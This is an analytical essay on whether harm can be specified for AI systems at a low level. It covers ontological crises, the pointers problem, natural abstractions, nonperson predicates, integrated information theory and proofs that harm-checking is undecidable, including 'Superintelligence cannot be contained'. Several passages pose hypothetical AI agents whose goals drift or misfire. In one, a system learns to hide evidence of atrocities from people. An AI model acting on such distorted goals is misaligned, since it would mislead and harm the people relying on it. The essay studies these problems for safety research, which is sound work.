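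The right translation also depends on what we value about the thing. If a machine replaced a diamond with its mirror image, atom for atom, the result would still be a diamond. A patient mirrored in the same way would have the same organs and chemical bonds but would starve, because the body's mirrored enzymes could not digest ordinary food. Geometrically, a reflection looks no more drastic than moving the patient a metre to the left, which is harmless. The machine would need information that we want patients to go on living to determine that the reflection matters for patients and not for diamonds.

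### Translating a goal from one model to another

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) treats this problem formally. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its original goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might have to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. If its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms, and it then adopts a quantum model that contains no reference to atoms, it can't tell which states to prefer.

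De Blanc considers models with a finite number of states. After each action, the model moves to a new state with some probability and produces a sensor reading that depends on that state. Let *O₀* be the old model and *O₁* the new one. The goal is a utility function *U* that assigns a number to each state of *O₀*. De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates each state of *O₁* into a state of *O₀*, or into several with different probabilities. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it translates into, written *U* ∘ φ.

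The map should depend only on how the two models behave, not on what anyone has called their states. De Blanc therefore looks for a φ, together with a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, that lets each model stand in for the other. Starting from a state of the new model, one can translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about sensor readings. The best pair of maps minimises

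Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where the sums run over all actions *x*. *Tˣ* contains the probabilities of moving between states after action *x*, and *A* contains the probabilities of the sensor readings. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search produced the translation in the second column of this table. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing on the third of the four original squares.

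| Square in the new model | Translation into the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the sensible answer and sends the agent to the right end. For the other goal, the correct answer depends on why the designers chose the third square. If they chose it because it was next to the right end, the agent should now stand on square 4, as the method recommends. If they chose it because it was two steps from the left end, the agent should stand on square 3. Both descriptions fitted the same square in the old model, so the old utility function contains no information about which one the designers meant.

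The formula for choosing φ doesn't include *U*. If the translation has to be inaccurate somewhere, it could therefore be inaccurate for the states that people care about most.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. If each model has only 30 bits of memory, φ is a table with about 10¹⁸ entries. The search for a good φ can get stuck, and the result above was the best of ten runs. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Eight years later, *Embedded Agency* still listed ontological crises as an open problem, along with how to combine models of the same world at different levels of description.

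### Some changes are easier than others

Pärnpuu argues that researchers have treated several different problems as one. Some changes of ontology only make a model more or less detailed. The easiest of these are simple reductions, which need only a bridge law, as with temperature. The concept of a burn from hot metal might survive a change in physics this way. Multiple realizability makes the translation harder, because the agent has to recognise what the many physical forms of something like pain have in common.

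The hardest changes of this kind involve incommensurability, a term associated with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. Newton and Einstein both used the word "mass", but Feyerabend held that their concepts have no logical relation, even though both theories describe the motion of the planets well. On this view, an agent could not use a bridge law or more data to work out how to carry over a goal about Newtonian mass. That may overstate the difficulty for everyday purposes. Einstein's theory gives nearly the same results as Newton's at low speeds, so a rule against dropping heavy objects on people would still apply.

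In other cases the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. Pärnpuu imagines an agent that drives people to work because this helps the economy. It then learns astronomy, concludes that a single car journey makes no difference to the universe, and loses interest in driving. Social context can also change. A few hundred years ago, many societies did not count enslaved people as persons, and a machine built on their definition would be disastrous by modern standards. Pärnpuu suggests that a machine could learn such concepts from people's language and behaviour, but a machine that learned this way in those societies would have copied their acceptance of slavery. A machine with a fixed, idealised definition might instead do things that nobody wanted.

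Harm raises most of these problems at once. Bridge laws may work for burns, but pain is probably multiply realizable, and "person" depends on social context. Mistakes will also be hard to notice. In a ranking that Pärnpuu reproduces, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong considered a change of ontology most dangerous if it added a lot of noise to an agent's goals, because people would struggle to detect this. The pump's change of units is fairly safe by comparison, since patients would soon complain that the pump refused every dose. If a new sensor instead reported glucose in plasma, where the figure is about 11 per cent higher than in whole blood, the pump would seem to work normally but miss some of the low readings that the old rule caught.

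### The pointers problem

A person's model of the world differs from a machine's in the same way that the old model differs from the new. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argues that human values are defined in terms of people's own models. Most of what people value, he says, consists of latent variables, which are things we infer instead of observing directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Our eyes receive light, for example, and we infer that there is a tree.

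This makes it hard to say what the inputs to human values are. They can't simply be complete low-level states of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They aren't people's beliefs about the world either, because someone who wants their children to be happy would not be satisfied with a convincing illusion. Wentworth accepts that the things people value depend, in principle, on the low-level state of the world. This is the supervenience claim again, and it still doesn't provide a way to get from one level to the other.

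Some latent variables may correspond to nothing. If a person cares about the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, that person's values can't be "actually satisfied", however much a machine knows about particles. Pärnpuu's example is a medieval designer who believes that witches cause disease and builds a machine that prevents disease by killing witches. A better model of the world contains no witches, so a literal translation of the goal refers to nothing. The wish to prevent disease should survive, and finding it requires knowing why the designer cared about witches.

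A machine could try to learn people's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking which they prefer. *The Pointers Problem* describes a world in which a genocide is taking place in a remote country. Most pictures of that world would not show the genocide, so people would mark the world down only if they saw evidence of it, such as news reports showing mass graves. The machine might then infer that people want genocides kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the machine's actions instead doesn't solve this, because they can't foresee all of an action's effects, and the action may not fit their model of the world at all. Genetic engineering, for example, might not have fitted the model of someone living before modern science.

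A machine that uses a person's model of the world inherits that person's mistakes, but if it uses its own model, it may have nothing that corresponds to what the person values. This dilemma is less severe for some concepts than for others. An alien with a completely different model could still notice that examining one tree provides information about other trees, so it would have a reason to group them together.

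### Do different learners find the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, the subject of AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), holds that a wide range of learners in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts, because the environment makes those concepts useful. If this is true of the concepts involved in harm, a machine could recover them from low-level data, and a change in the low-level description would matter much less.

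Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a precise condition under which one agent's latent variable is sure to have a counterpart in another's. Take two parts of the world, *X₁* and *X₂*, and a latent variable Λ. Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Mediation means that once Λ is known, neither part provides any further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ, with at most a small remaining uncertainty ε. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas in a container. The temperature can be worked out from any small region, and once it is known, the exact positions of molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a distant one.

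Similarly, suppose a nurse takes two blood samples from a patient at the same time, one from each arm. Either sample is enough to determine the blood's composition, including its glucose level. Once we know the composition, the arrangement of molecules in one sample gives us almost no further information about the other. The composition is therefore approximately a natural latent.

Suppose a person and a machine assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in the two samples, and each one's latent variables explain the whole connection between the samples. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the person's latent variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the machine's, whatever variables the machine uses, if and only if the person's variable is natural. Whatever explains the connection between the samples must contain any information they both carry. Since each sample alone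 reveals the composition, the machine's variables must determine it too. Conversely, the machine could use the full details of either sample as its latent variable, so the guarantee holds only if each sample alone determines the person's variable, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. It improves on de Blanc's method because it identifies concepts that are safe to use before anyone knows what the new model will be. But it shows only that a translation exists, and the agents still have to find it. Many pairs of observables also have no natural latent.

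Harm, as the counterfactual account defines it, often fails the redundancy condition. In the earlier example of treatment 2, half of the patients who died would have lived without it, so a record of the treatment and the death leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether the treatment did harm. A defender can reply that harm need not be a natural latent, as long as it can be calculated from variables that are. If the dose, the patient's allergy and the patient's chances without treatment all carry over to the new model, so does any formula that combines them. This is perhaps the most promising route to a low-level specification of harm, but the formula also needs a baseline and a measure of welfare, and it isn't clear that either is natural.

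### The evidence for convergence

Experiments with neural networks provide some support for the hypothesis. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks become more alike internally as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the evidence for this convergence was a statistical artifact. Larger networks have more internal numbers and more layers to compare, so they score higher on common measures of similarity even if they have nothing in common.

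Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer matched their text, then measuring how much similarity remained by chance. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. One standard measure compares the pattern of similarities among all the items. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, and its correlation with ability stayed at about 0.85. The models increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

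*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the agreement extends beyond neighbours. The paper links all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, and finds that the networks of more capable models have more links in common. When the links also had to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. So models seem to converge on which things belong together more than on exact distances. This is encouraging for shared concepts, but less so for a condition such as "this weighted sum of activations exceeds 3.1", which depends on the numbers in one particular model.

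Models may also be similar for reasons other than the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks with random settings were even more alike than trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from their shared design. This explanation is less convincing for Gröger and colleagues' result, because their models processed different kinds of input.

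Some evidence also comes from people. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a method for recovering a shared space from different people's brain data without first matching their responses to the same stimuli. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025), Iaia, Choksi and colleagues asked 40 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three German nouns and compared their choices with five language models. The correlation between human and model similarities ranged from 0.14 to 0.53. A substantial part of it came from concreteness (how closely a word is tied to the senses) and not from the other word features they tested. The study used only 40 nouns and older models such as GPT-2, but it suggests that people and models may sort words alike without sharing everything the words mean.

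### From "tree" to "harm"

The main objection to relying on natural abstractions here is that learners may converge on "tree" but not on "harm". *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), an essay by someone studying Wentworth's work, criticises that work for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely discussing concepts such as friendship or goodness. A reader's comment adds that the meaning of some words, including "pest" and "contamination", includes a judgement of good or bad. An alien biologist would have good reason to distinguish beetles from spiders, but no reason to group beetles, rats and mould together as pests without knowing what people want to protect.

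Language models have internal representations of moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they distinguish between kinds of moral concern much as people do when labelling text. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) studied directions in the models' activations that correspond to concerns such as care, which involves protecting people from harm. It compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.26 for the moral concerns and 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. All the models came from one family, OLMo.

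These results show that a machine can learn something like our concept of harm. They are much weaker evidence that the concept is natural, because the models learned it from human writing. A learner trained only on particles, or even only on animal behaviour, would be a better test. Even with human writing, the convergence has limits. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found little evidence that a model's moral judgements follow a shared structure of values across languages.

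A defender of the hypothesis can answer that any machine that predicts people well will need a model of what they call harmful, since this affects what they say, buy, forbid and punish. That seems right, and it suggests that "what people call harm" may be a natural concept even if harm itself is not. But people can be wrong about what is harmful, as doctors were when they bled their patients. The machine would also be learning the concept from people rather than deriving it from physics.

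In one of Wentworth and Lorell's calculations, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority result of the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, for which the majority in one batch is very weak evidence of the majority in the other.

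We can replace the flips with people's judgments about whether an event was harmful. Nearly everyone would say that a poisoning was, so any large group would show the general view. If opinion is evenly split about an operation that prolonged a painful life, two machines that each learned from a different thousand people would both learn that people disagree. But if each had to store one bit, "harmful" or "harmless", they could easily store opposite ones.

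## Could a computation be harmful in itself?

So far, the harm has happened to people outside the machine, so we could not tell from the insulin pump's bits whether a dose was harmful. But if a computer simulated a human brain in enough detail to produce experiences, and the simulated brain was in agony, the victim would be part of the computation. We would not need to look outside the computer to find the suffering.

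Whether a computation could be harmful in itself depends largely on whether functionalism is true. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, and Putnam's proposal about pain was an early version. Computational functionalists add that a computation can play this role, so anything that runs the right computation has the mental state, whatever it is made of. If they are right, the pump objection doesn't apply to suffering, because two computers running the same computation would contain the same suffering even if one were in a hospital and the other in an empty desert.

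Whether making a simulated mind suffer counts as harming it depends on the account of harm. On Harman's account, causing pain is enough. The counterfactual account also depends on how well off the mind would otherwise have been, and it is unclear whether that question has an answer if the mind would not otherwise have existed.

Part of the pump objection returns if content externalism is true, meaning that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. Suppose two identical simulated minds are each grieving for a daughter. One had a daughter, a simulated person whom someone deleted, while the other has only false memories of one. They feel the same distress, but only the first has lost a child. A predicate on the computation could detect the distress but not the loss. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that even what an experience feels like depends on the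 history that gave the underlying state its function. If he is right, identical computations could also differ in pain, and the pump objection would apply in full.

### Ruling people out

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky worried that an AI might create people by accident. To predict people accurately, an AI may build detailed models of them, and a sufficiently detailed model of a person may be a person. The AI might try billions of these models and delete each one that made a bad prediction.

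Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a nonperson predicate, which returns 1 for every computation that is a person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else. A 0 therefore means that the computation is definitely not a person, while a 1 leaves open whether it is.

A nonperson predicate is easier to achieve than a definition of "person", which has to be right about every computation, including a simulated chimpanzee or a crude model of a human being. The predicate can return 1 for all the hard cases. It needs only a condition that guarantees no person is present, such as being a program that adds two numbers and stops.

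Designers can also build the test gradually by adding predicates. Let *P* be the set of computations that are people, and let *S₁*, *S₂* and so on be the sets of computations that different predicates classify as not people. If none of these sets overlaps *P*, their union doesn't either, so it is safe to run any computation in the union. The predicates would together define *P* only if the union contained every computation outside *P*.

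A predicate that always returns 1 never makes a dangerous mistake, but it is useless. A useful predicate must classify some programs that model people well as not being people, or the AI won't be able to predict anyone's behaviour. Yudkowsky had no non-trivial example. He thought half an understanding of consciousness would be enough in theory, but doubted that anyone could stop being confused about only half of it. Butnaru, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, adds that the test must not itself create a person, so it can't run the program to see what happens.

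Also, not everything that can suffer is a person. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that personhood might be a sliding scale, with dogs mattering less than humans and flies less than dogs. A predicate could correctly classify a simulated dog as a nonperson even though the dog was in pain. To exclude suffering, designers would need a similar one-sided test that also covered animals and any other minds that can suffer.

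### What is a rock computing?

All these predicates apply to computations, so applying them to a physical object requires knowing which computations it runs. John Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued that on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of movement among its molecules had the same structure as the program.

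In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out and criticises a detailed example from Putnam. Putnam describes an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, that alternates between states A and B. He then divides seven minutes of a rock's history into seven physical states, which all differ because radiation and other outside influences keep changing the rock slightly.

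| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

We can define physical state *a* as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and *b* as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock then alternates between *a* and *b* just as the automaton alternates between A and B. The same method works for any automaton that takes no inputs, including a self-contained simulation of a mind in agony. If matching states in this way were enough to run a computation, every rock would contain that agony, and a predicate for suffering computations would apply to every ordinary object.

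Chalmers replies that the rock matches only one run of the automaton. A system runs a program only if it would also have behaved correctly in circumstances that never arose. If the automaton has a rule that state C leads to state D, the rock needs a counterpart of C that would have led to the counterpart of D, even if the automaton never entered C. Slightly different weather might also have stopped the rock from moving from *a* to *b*.

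This requirement alone doesn't solve the problem. Chalmers shows that any object containing a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings meets it for every automaton without inputs. The clock provides a reliable sequence of states, and the dial provides extra sequences for states the automaton never enters. Automata with inputs are harder to match, because the object would have had to respond correctly to different inputs. But an object that also records its inputs can match any automaton with the same outward behaviour. Suppose one program outputs 0 for every number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. A device that outputs 0 and records its inputs would count as running both.

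Chalmers therefore requires the parts to match as well. In a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of components, and the rules specify how each component's next value depends on the current values and inputs. A physical system runs the automaton only if separate regions of it correspond to the components and affect one another as the rules specify. An object could fake this by recording the entire previous state in every component, but with three components it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such fakes remain logically possible, and that requiring separate regions may exclude some genuine computers, because they can move a piece of data around in memory.

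Searle had considered tighter definitions but thought they would not help, because nothing in physics is a 0 or a 1 until someone treats it as one. Chalmers has the stronger argument. People choose which voltage to call 1, but whether one transistor would have switched if another had been on is a physical fact. An object can still run more than one computation. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories of implementation allow one system to run several complex automata at once, which would give it several minds if computation is enough for a mind. A test for suffering would then have to cover all the computations in a machine, including any that its programmers did not intend.

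The appeal to unused possibilities faces an objection. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, on which every open system reproduces the trace of a program's run (the states it actually passes through) over a limited time. This raises the question of whether experience depends on anything more than the trace. Chalmers mentions a case from the philosopher Tim Maudlin in which someone blocks a connection in an idle part of a machine. Everything that happens in the machine stays the same, but it no longer runs the same computation, because it would respond differently to some inputs. If pain depended on the computation, blocking the idle connection could end it, which is hard to believe.

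If Chalmers is right, even a complete log of a computer's bits would not be enough to tell whether the computer ran a suffering mind. We would also need to know how the machine would respond to changes, which engineers can work out from its circuits.

### Listing the computations a world runs

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel propose a formal way to decide which computations a physical world runs. Their agent assigns value to these computations rather than to physical states. This would avoid the ontological crises that the diamond maximizer faced, because an agent that replaces a physics of atoms with one of quantum fields can still ask whether a program is running.

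A later revision, *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, explains the idea more simply. Imagine a set of answer sheets, each listing an output for every program of interest. Most of the sheets contain mistakes. Let α be the set of sheets compatible with everything in a given physical history. A computation is "instantiated", meaning the world runs it, if every sheet in α gives the same answer for it. If one sheet in α gives 16 for 7 × 9 and another gives 42, then nothing in that history depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out on a calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

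For example, suppose two programs can each output 0 or 1, so the possible sheets are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If α contains 10 and 11, the world runs the first program but not the second. The formalism also allows intermediate cases. If α contains 00 and 11, the world depends on whether the two outputs are equal but not on the value of either one.

The bridge transform is a function that uses an agent's beliefs about programs and physics to work out which computations are running. Roughly, it compares what the physical world would be like if a program had different outputs. Suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if a program output 1, and 0.2 if it output 0. These probabilities differ by 0.7, so the transform allows at most a 0.3 probability that the program is not running. If the lamp were equally likely to be on in both cases, this probability could be as high as 1.

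The comparison requires the agent to be uncertain about the program's output. According to a reply in the discussion of Kosoy and Appel's essay, the universe always counts as running "2 + 2". Whether a program counts as running therefore depends partly on what the agent doesn't already know about mathematics.

The original version had two features that made it unsuitable for preventing suffering. It could establish that a computation was running but never that one was not, because a closer look at the world might always reveal it. A nonperson predicate needs certainty that a computation is not running. The original version also required that running more computations never made things worse by the agent's standards, so the agent could not prefer an empty world to one full of agony. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that people seem to have such preferences.

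The revision uses a different bridge transform that removes both restrictions. An agent could then object to a computation involving suffering wherever it ran, including inside the agent's own predictions, and use rough estimates instead of detailed simulations of people. A drawback of the new transform is that narrowing the agent's initial beliefs can add possibilities that it had excluded. In both versions, someone has to tell the agent which computations involve suffering.

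### Integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, locates consciousness in physical causal structure instead of computation. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives conditions that in principle determine whether any system of units is conscious, to what degree and in what way.

*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the theory assesses whether a patch of matter is conscious. One divides the patch into units and uses their physical mechanisms to calculate how its present state constrains its previous and next states. The quantity φₛ measures how much of this information belongs to the whole patch and not to its separate parts. For example, if two switches each copy the other's last position, cutting the connections between them destroys the information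 about what each will do next. If each switch keeps its own position instead, cutting the pair in two loses no information. According to the theory, a patch is conscious only if its φₛ is higher than that of every patch that overlaps it. Another quantity, Φ, gives the amount of consciousness.

On this theory, a computer's program does not determine whether the computer is conscious. Two systems can have the same inputs and outputs, and even go through the same overall changes of state, but differ in integrated information, according to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025). *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that the theory implies even a flawless brain simulation on a conventional computer would not be conscious.

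IIT would also provide a simple nonperson predicate. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) explains that the theory implies a system without feedback loops cannot be conscious. An engineer could therefore rule out consciousness in a circuit by checking that signals only travel forward through it. The engineer would have to check the physical circuit rather than just the program, because a program without feedback loops can run on a chip that has them.

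Functionalists reject this emphasis on hardware. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) respond to the point that simulated water makes nothing wet. They argue that if consciousness consists in a certain causal organisation, a computer that really has this organisation is conscious, even if people call what it does a simulation. They require the computer's internal mechanisms to respond to interventions in the right way, so a table listing a reply to every possible series of inputs would not qualify, even if it behaved exactly like a person. Their conclusion depends on the premise that consciousness consists in causal organisation, and it leaves open which organisation matters.

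IIT also has mathematical problems. Its formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present one. At the levels of detail scientists typically use to model brains, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formulas have no unique answer. Barrett and colleagues conclude that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems, and note that nobody has calculated it for one. Researchers have measured related quantities in patients' brains, but these proxies do not approximate Φ.

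The theory also gives some implausible answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of inactive logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ. Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid would experience only an unchanging empty space, which is a minimal experience however high its Φ. They also accept that, on IIT, all matter belongs to some conscious patch, though nearly all patches have hardly any experience. A predicate for consciousness would then apply everywhere, so a designer would need a further condition to pick out the minds that matter.

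The most serious objection to using IIT to specify harm is that it may not distinguish agony from pleasure. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how the theory could capture the capacity for suffering, and if it can't, a high Φ is no evidence of harm.

### Which views would allow a low-level predicate?

If computational functionalism and Chalmers's account of implementation are both true, whether a machine suffers depends only on its parts and how they affect one another. The condition for suffering would then be low-level and would not mention the machine's surroundings. Nobody has written this condition, and because pain is multiply realizable, it would have to cover very different programs. If Searle is right, no condition on computations could work, but suffering might still be a low-level property of living tissue, since he holds that brains produce minds through their biology.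 Infra-Bayesian physicalism would state the condition in terms of computations but apply it to an agent's model of the world instead of directly to a physical state.

IIT comes closest to defining harm directly in terms of physical states and mechanisms, provided that someone repairs its formulas and adds an account of suffering. Whether a computer was harmed would also depend on what it was connected to. A conscious patch must have a higher φₛ than every patch that overlaps it, so connecting a machine to a larger, more integrated system could end the machine's separate experience without changing its own state.

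This disagreement affects how a cautious designer could use nonperson predicates. The designer can safely run every program that at least one predicate clears only if all the predicates are certain to be right. If the predicates come from rival theories, the designer should run only programs that all the plausible theories clear. A program that adds two numbers on a circuit without feedback would pass under all of them. A detailed simulation of a person on an ordinary computer would pass under IIT, but a functionalist would have to answer "don't know".

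## Can a program decide whether another program will do harm?

A nonperson predicate sorts programs before anyone runs them. A designer would also want a checker that reads any program's code and reports correctly whether running it will hurt people outside the machine. Several researchers have argued that such a checker is mathematically impossible. Their proofs are largely sound, but they start from a given definition of harm, so they don't show that harm can't be defined.

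### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The proofs go back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written such a checker. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G runs forever if the program stops, and stops if the program runs forever. If we give G its own code, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't exist. Questions that no program can answer correctly in every case are called undecidable.

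In 1953, H. G. Rice extended this result to nearly every property of what programs compute. Each program computes a function, which gives an output for each input on which the program stops and no output for the rest. A property of functions is trivial if every computable function has it or none does. By Rice's theorem, a property of computable functions is decidable if and only if it is trivial (as stated in Fox, 2024, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*).

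One property a program can have is outputting 50 for at least one input. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, we could write a new program that ignores its own input, runs T on I, and then outputs 50. The new program has the property exactly when T stops on I. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction works for any non-trivial property if the new program computes a suitable function instead of outputting 50.

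People often overlook two limits of the theorem. Fox stresses that it rules out an algorithm that works for every function, not one that works for a particular function. It also applies only to what a program computes, not to how it is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of having at most 100 states, which is true of only some programs but can be checked by counting.

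Computer viruses are an early case of the same difficulty in computer security. Cohen (1987) concluded in *Computer Viruses* that defending against them is infeasible in large classes of systems. *Cure of Computer Viruses* sets out the central argument as a short program that runs a supposedly perfect virus detector on its own code. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing; otherwise, it infects other programs, so the detector is wrong in both cases. This difficulty arises even though the definition of a virus is not in doubt. Antivirus software can still catch a great many viruses, and Evans (2017) says in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the impossibility result does not make detection hopeless.

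### The harming problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this kind of argument to harm. Their "harming problem" is to compute a function Harm(R, D), which is true if running program R on input D will harm humans and false otherwise. To show that no program can compute it, they use a program with two steps:

HaltHarm(T, I): run T on I; then run HarmHumans()

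Here HarmHumans() is an explicit program that harms people and takes a finite time. HaltHarm runs HarmHumans() if T stops on I, but never reaches it if T runs forever. If some program could compute Harm for every R and D, we could find out whether T stops on I by computing Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)), without running T. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T and I, so no program can compute Harm for every R and D.

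Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligent machine, where containing it means running all of its harmless programs and none of its harmful ones. They assume that the machine can run any program and that its language includes at least one harmful operation.

The proof also assumes that running T is harmless, because a Turing machine is isolated from the world. This assumption can fail for an insulin pump, because the controller delivers no insulin while it is busy running T, which can also harm the patient. HaltHarm would then do harm whether or not T stopped, so we could not use a correct verdict to determine whether T stops. An easy repair is to have the controller give normal doses while running T one step at a time in the background, and give an overdose only if T stops.

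If some computations can suffer, T might also do harm simply by running. We can avoid this by restricting T to programs that search for whole-number solutions to polynomial equations. It is hard to believe that trying numbers in an equation hurts anyone, and whether such a search will succeed is also undecidable.

### Deciding harm and defining it

The proof doesn't depend on HarmHumans() harming anyone. If we replace it with an instruction to flash a light, the same argument shows that no program can decide which programs will flash the light. Yet this condition is easy to define in terms of machine instructions, since a program meets it if it will execute the instruction that flashes the light. The condition is true or false of every program, and undecidability means only that no single procedure can find the right answer for all of them.

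The proof is therefore about detection. The image classifier is the reverse case, since it detects cats well even though nobody can define a cat in pixels. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a "best-case scenario" in which someone has already written perfectly reliable rules for preventing harm. More recent work makes similar assumptions. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, extends the proof but notes that its forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, likewise start from a program already identified as dangerous, because they consider danger more of an ethical and philosophical problem than a computational one.

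### One function in two settings

Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to "harm humans", but the theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes. Harm depends on the setting as well, so the theorem does not apply to it. The pump's controller, for example, can compute the same function when it saves a patient and when it kills one.

If we do specify the setting, our choice affects whether an algorithm can decide which programs are harmful, even though the programs stay the same. Suppose the pump is attached to a small child whom a dose of 10 units would kill at any time. A program is then harmful if it ever commands such a dose, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. Now suppose the tube leads permanently into a test bottle. No program can hurt anyone by delivering insulin, so this kind of harm is a trivial property, and a checker that always outputs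 "harmless" is always right.

Alfonseca and colleagues partly allow for this, because the input D in Harm(R, D) can describe the state of the world. But someone still has to supply a correct description and determine which actions would be harmful in that world.

The usual form of Rice's theorem considers only a program's final results, but a program can also do harm before it finishes, or without ever finishing. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a version of the theorem for traces, the sequences of actions that programs perform. It implies that even given a list of harmful actions, which someone has to write, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever perform one of them.

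### Every program or a particular one

The proofs do not rule out determining that a particular program is safe. For example, a pump program that contains no instruction to drive the motor, and has no way to create or call one, will never deliver an overdose. For any single program and a fixed definition of harm, either a checker that always prints "harmful" or one that always prints "harmless" is correct, but it can be hard to know which.

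Pérez-Acle describes a program whose safety is unknown. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. There is no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass every time-limited test anyone has run, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

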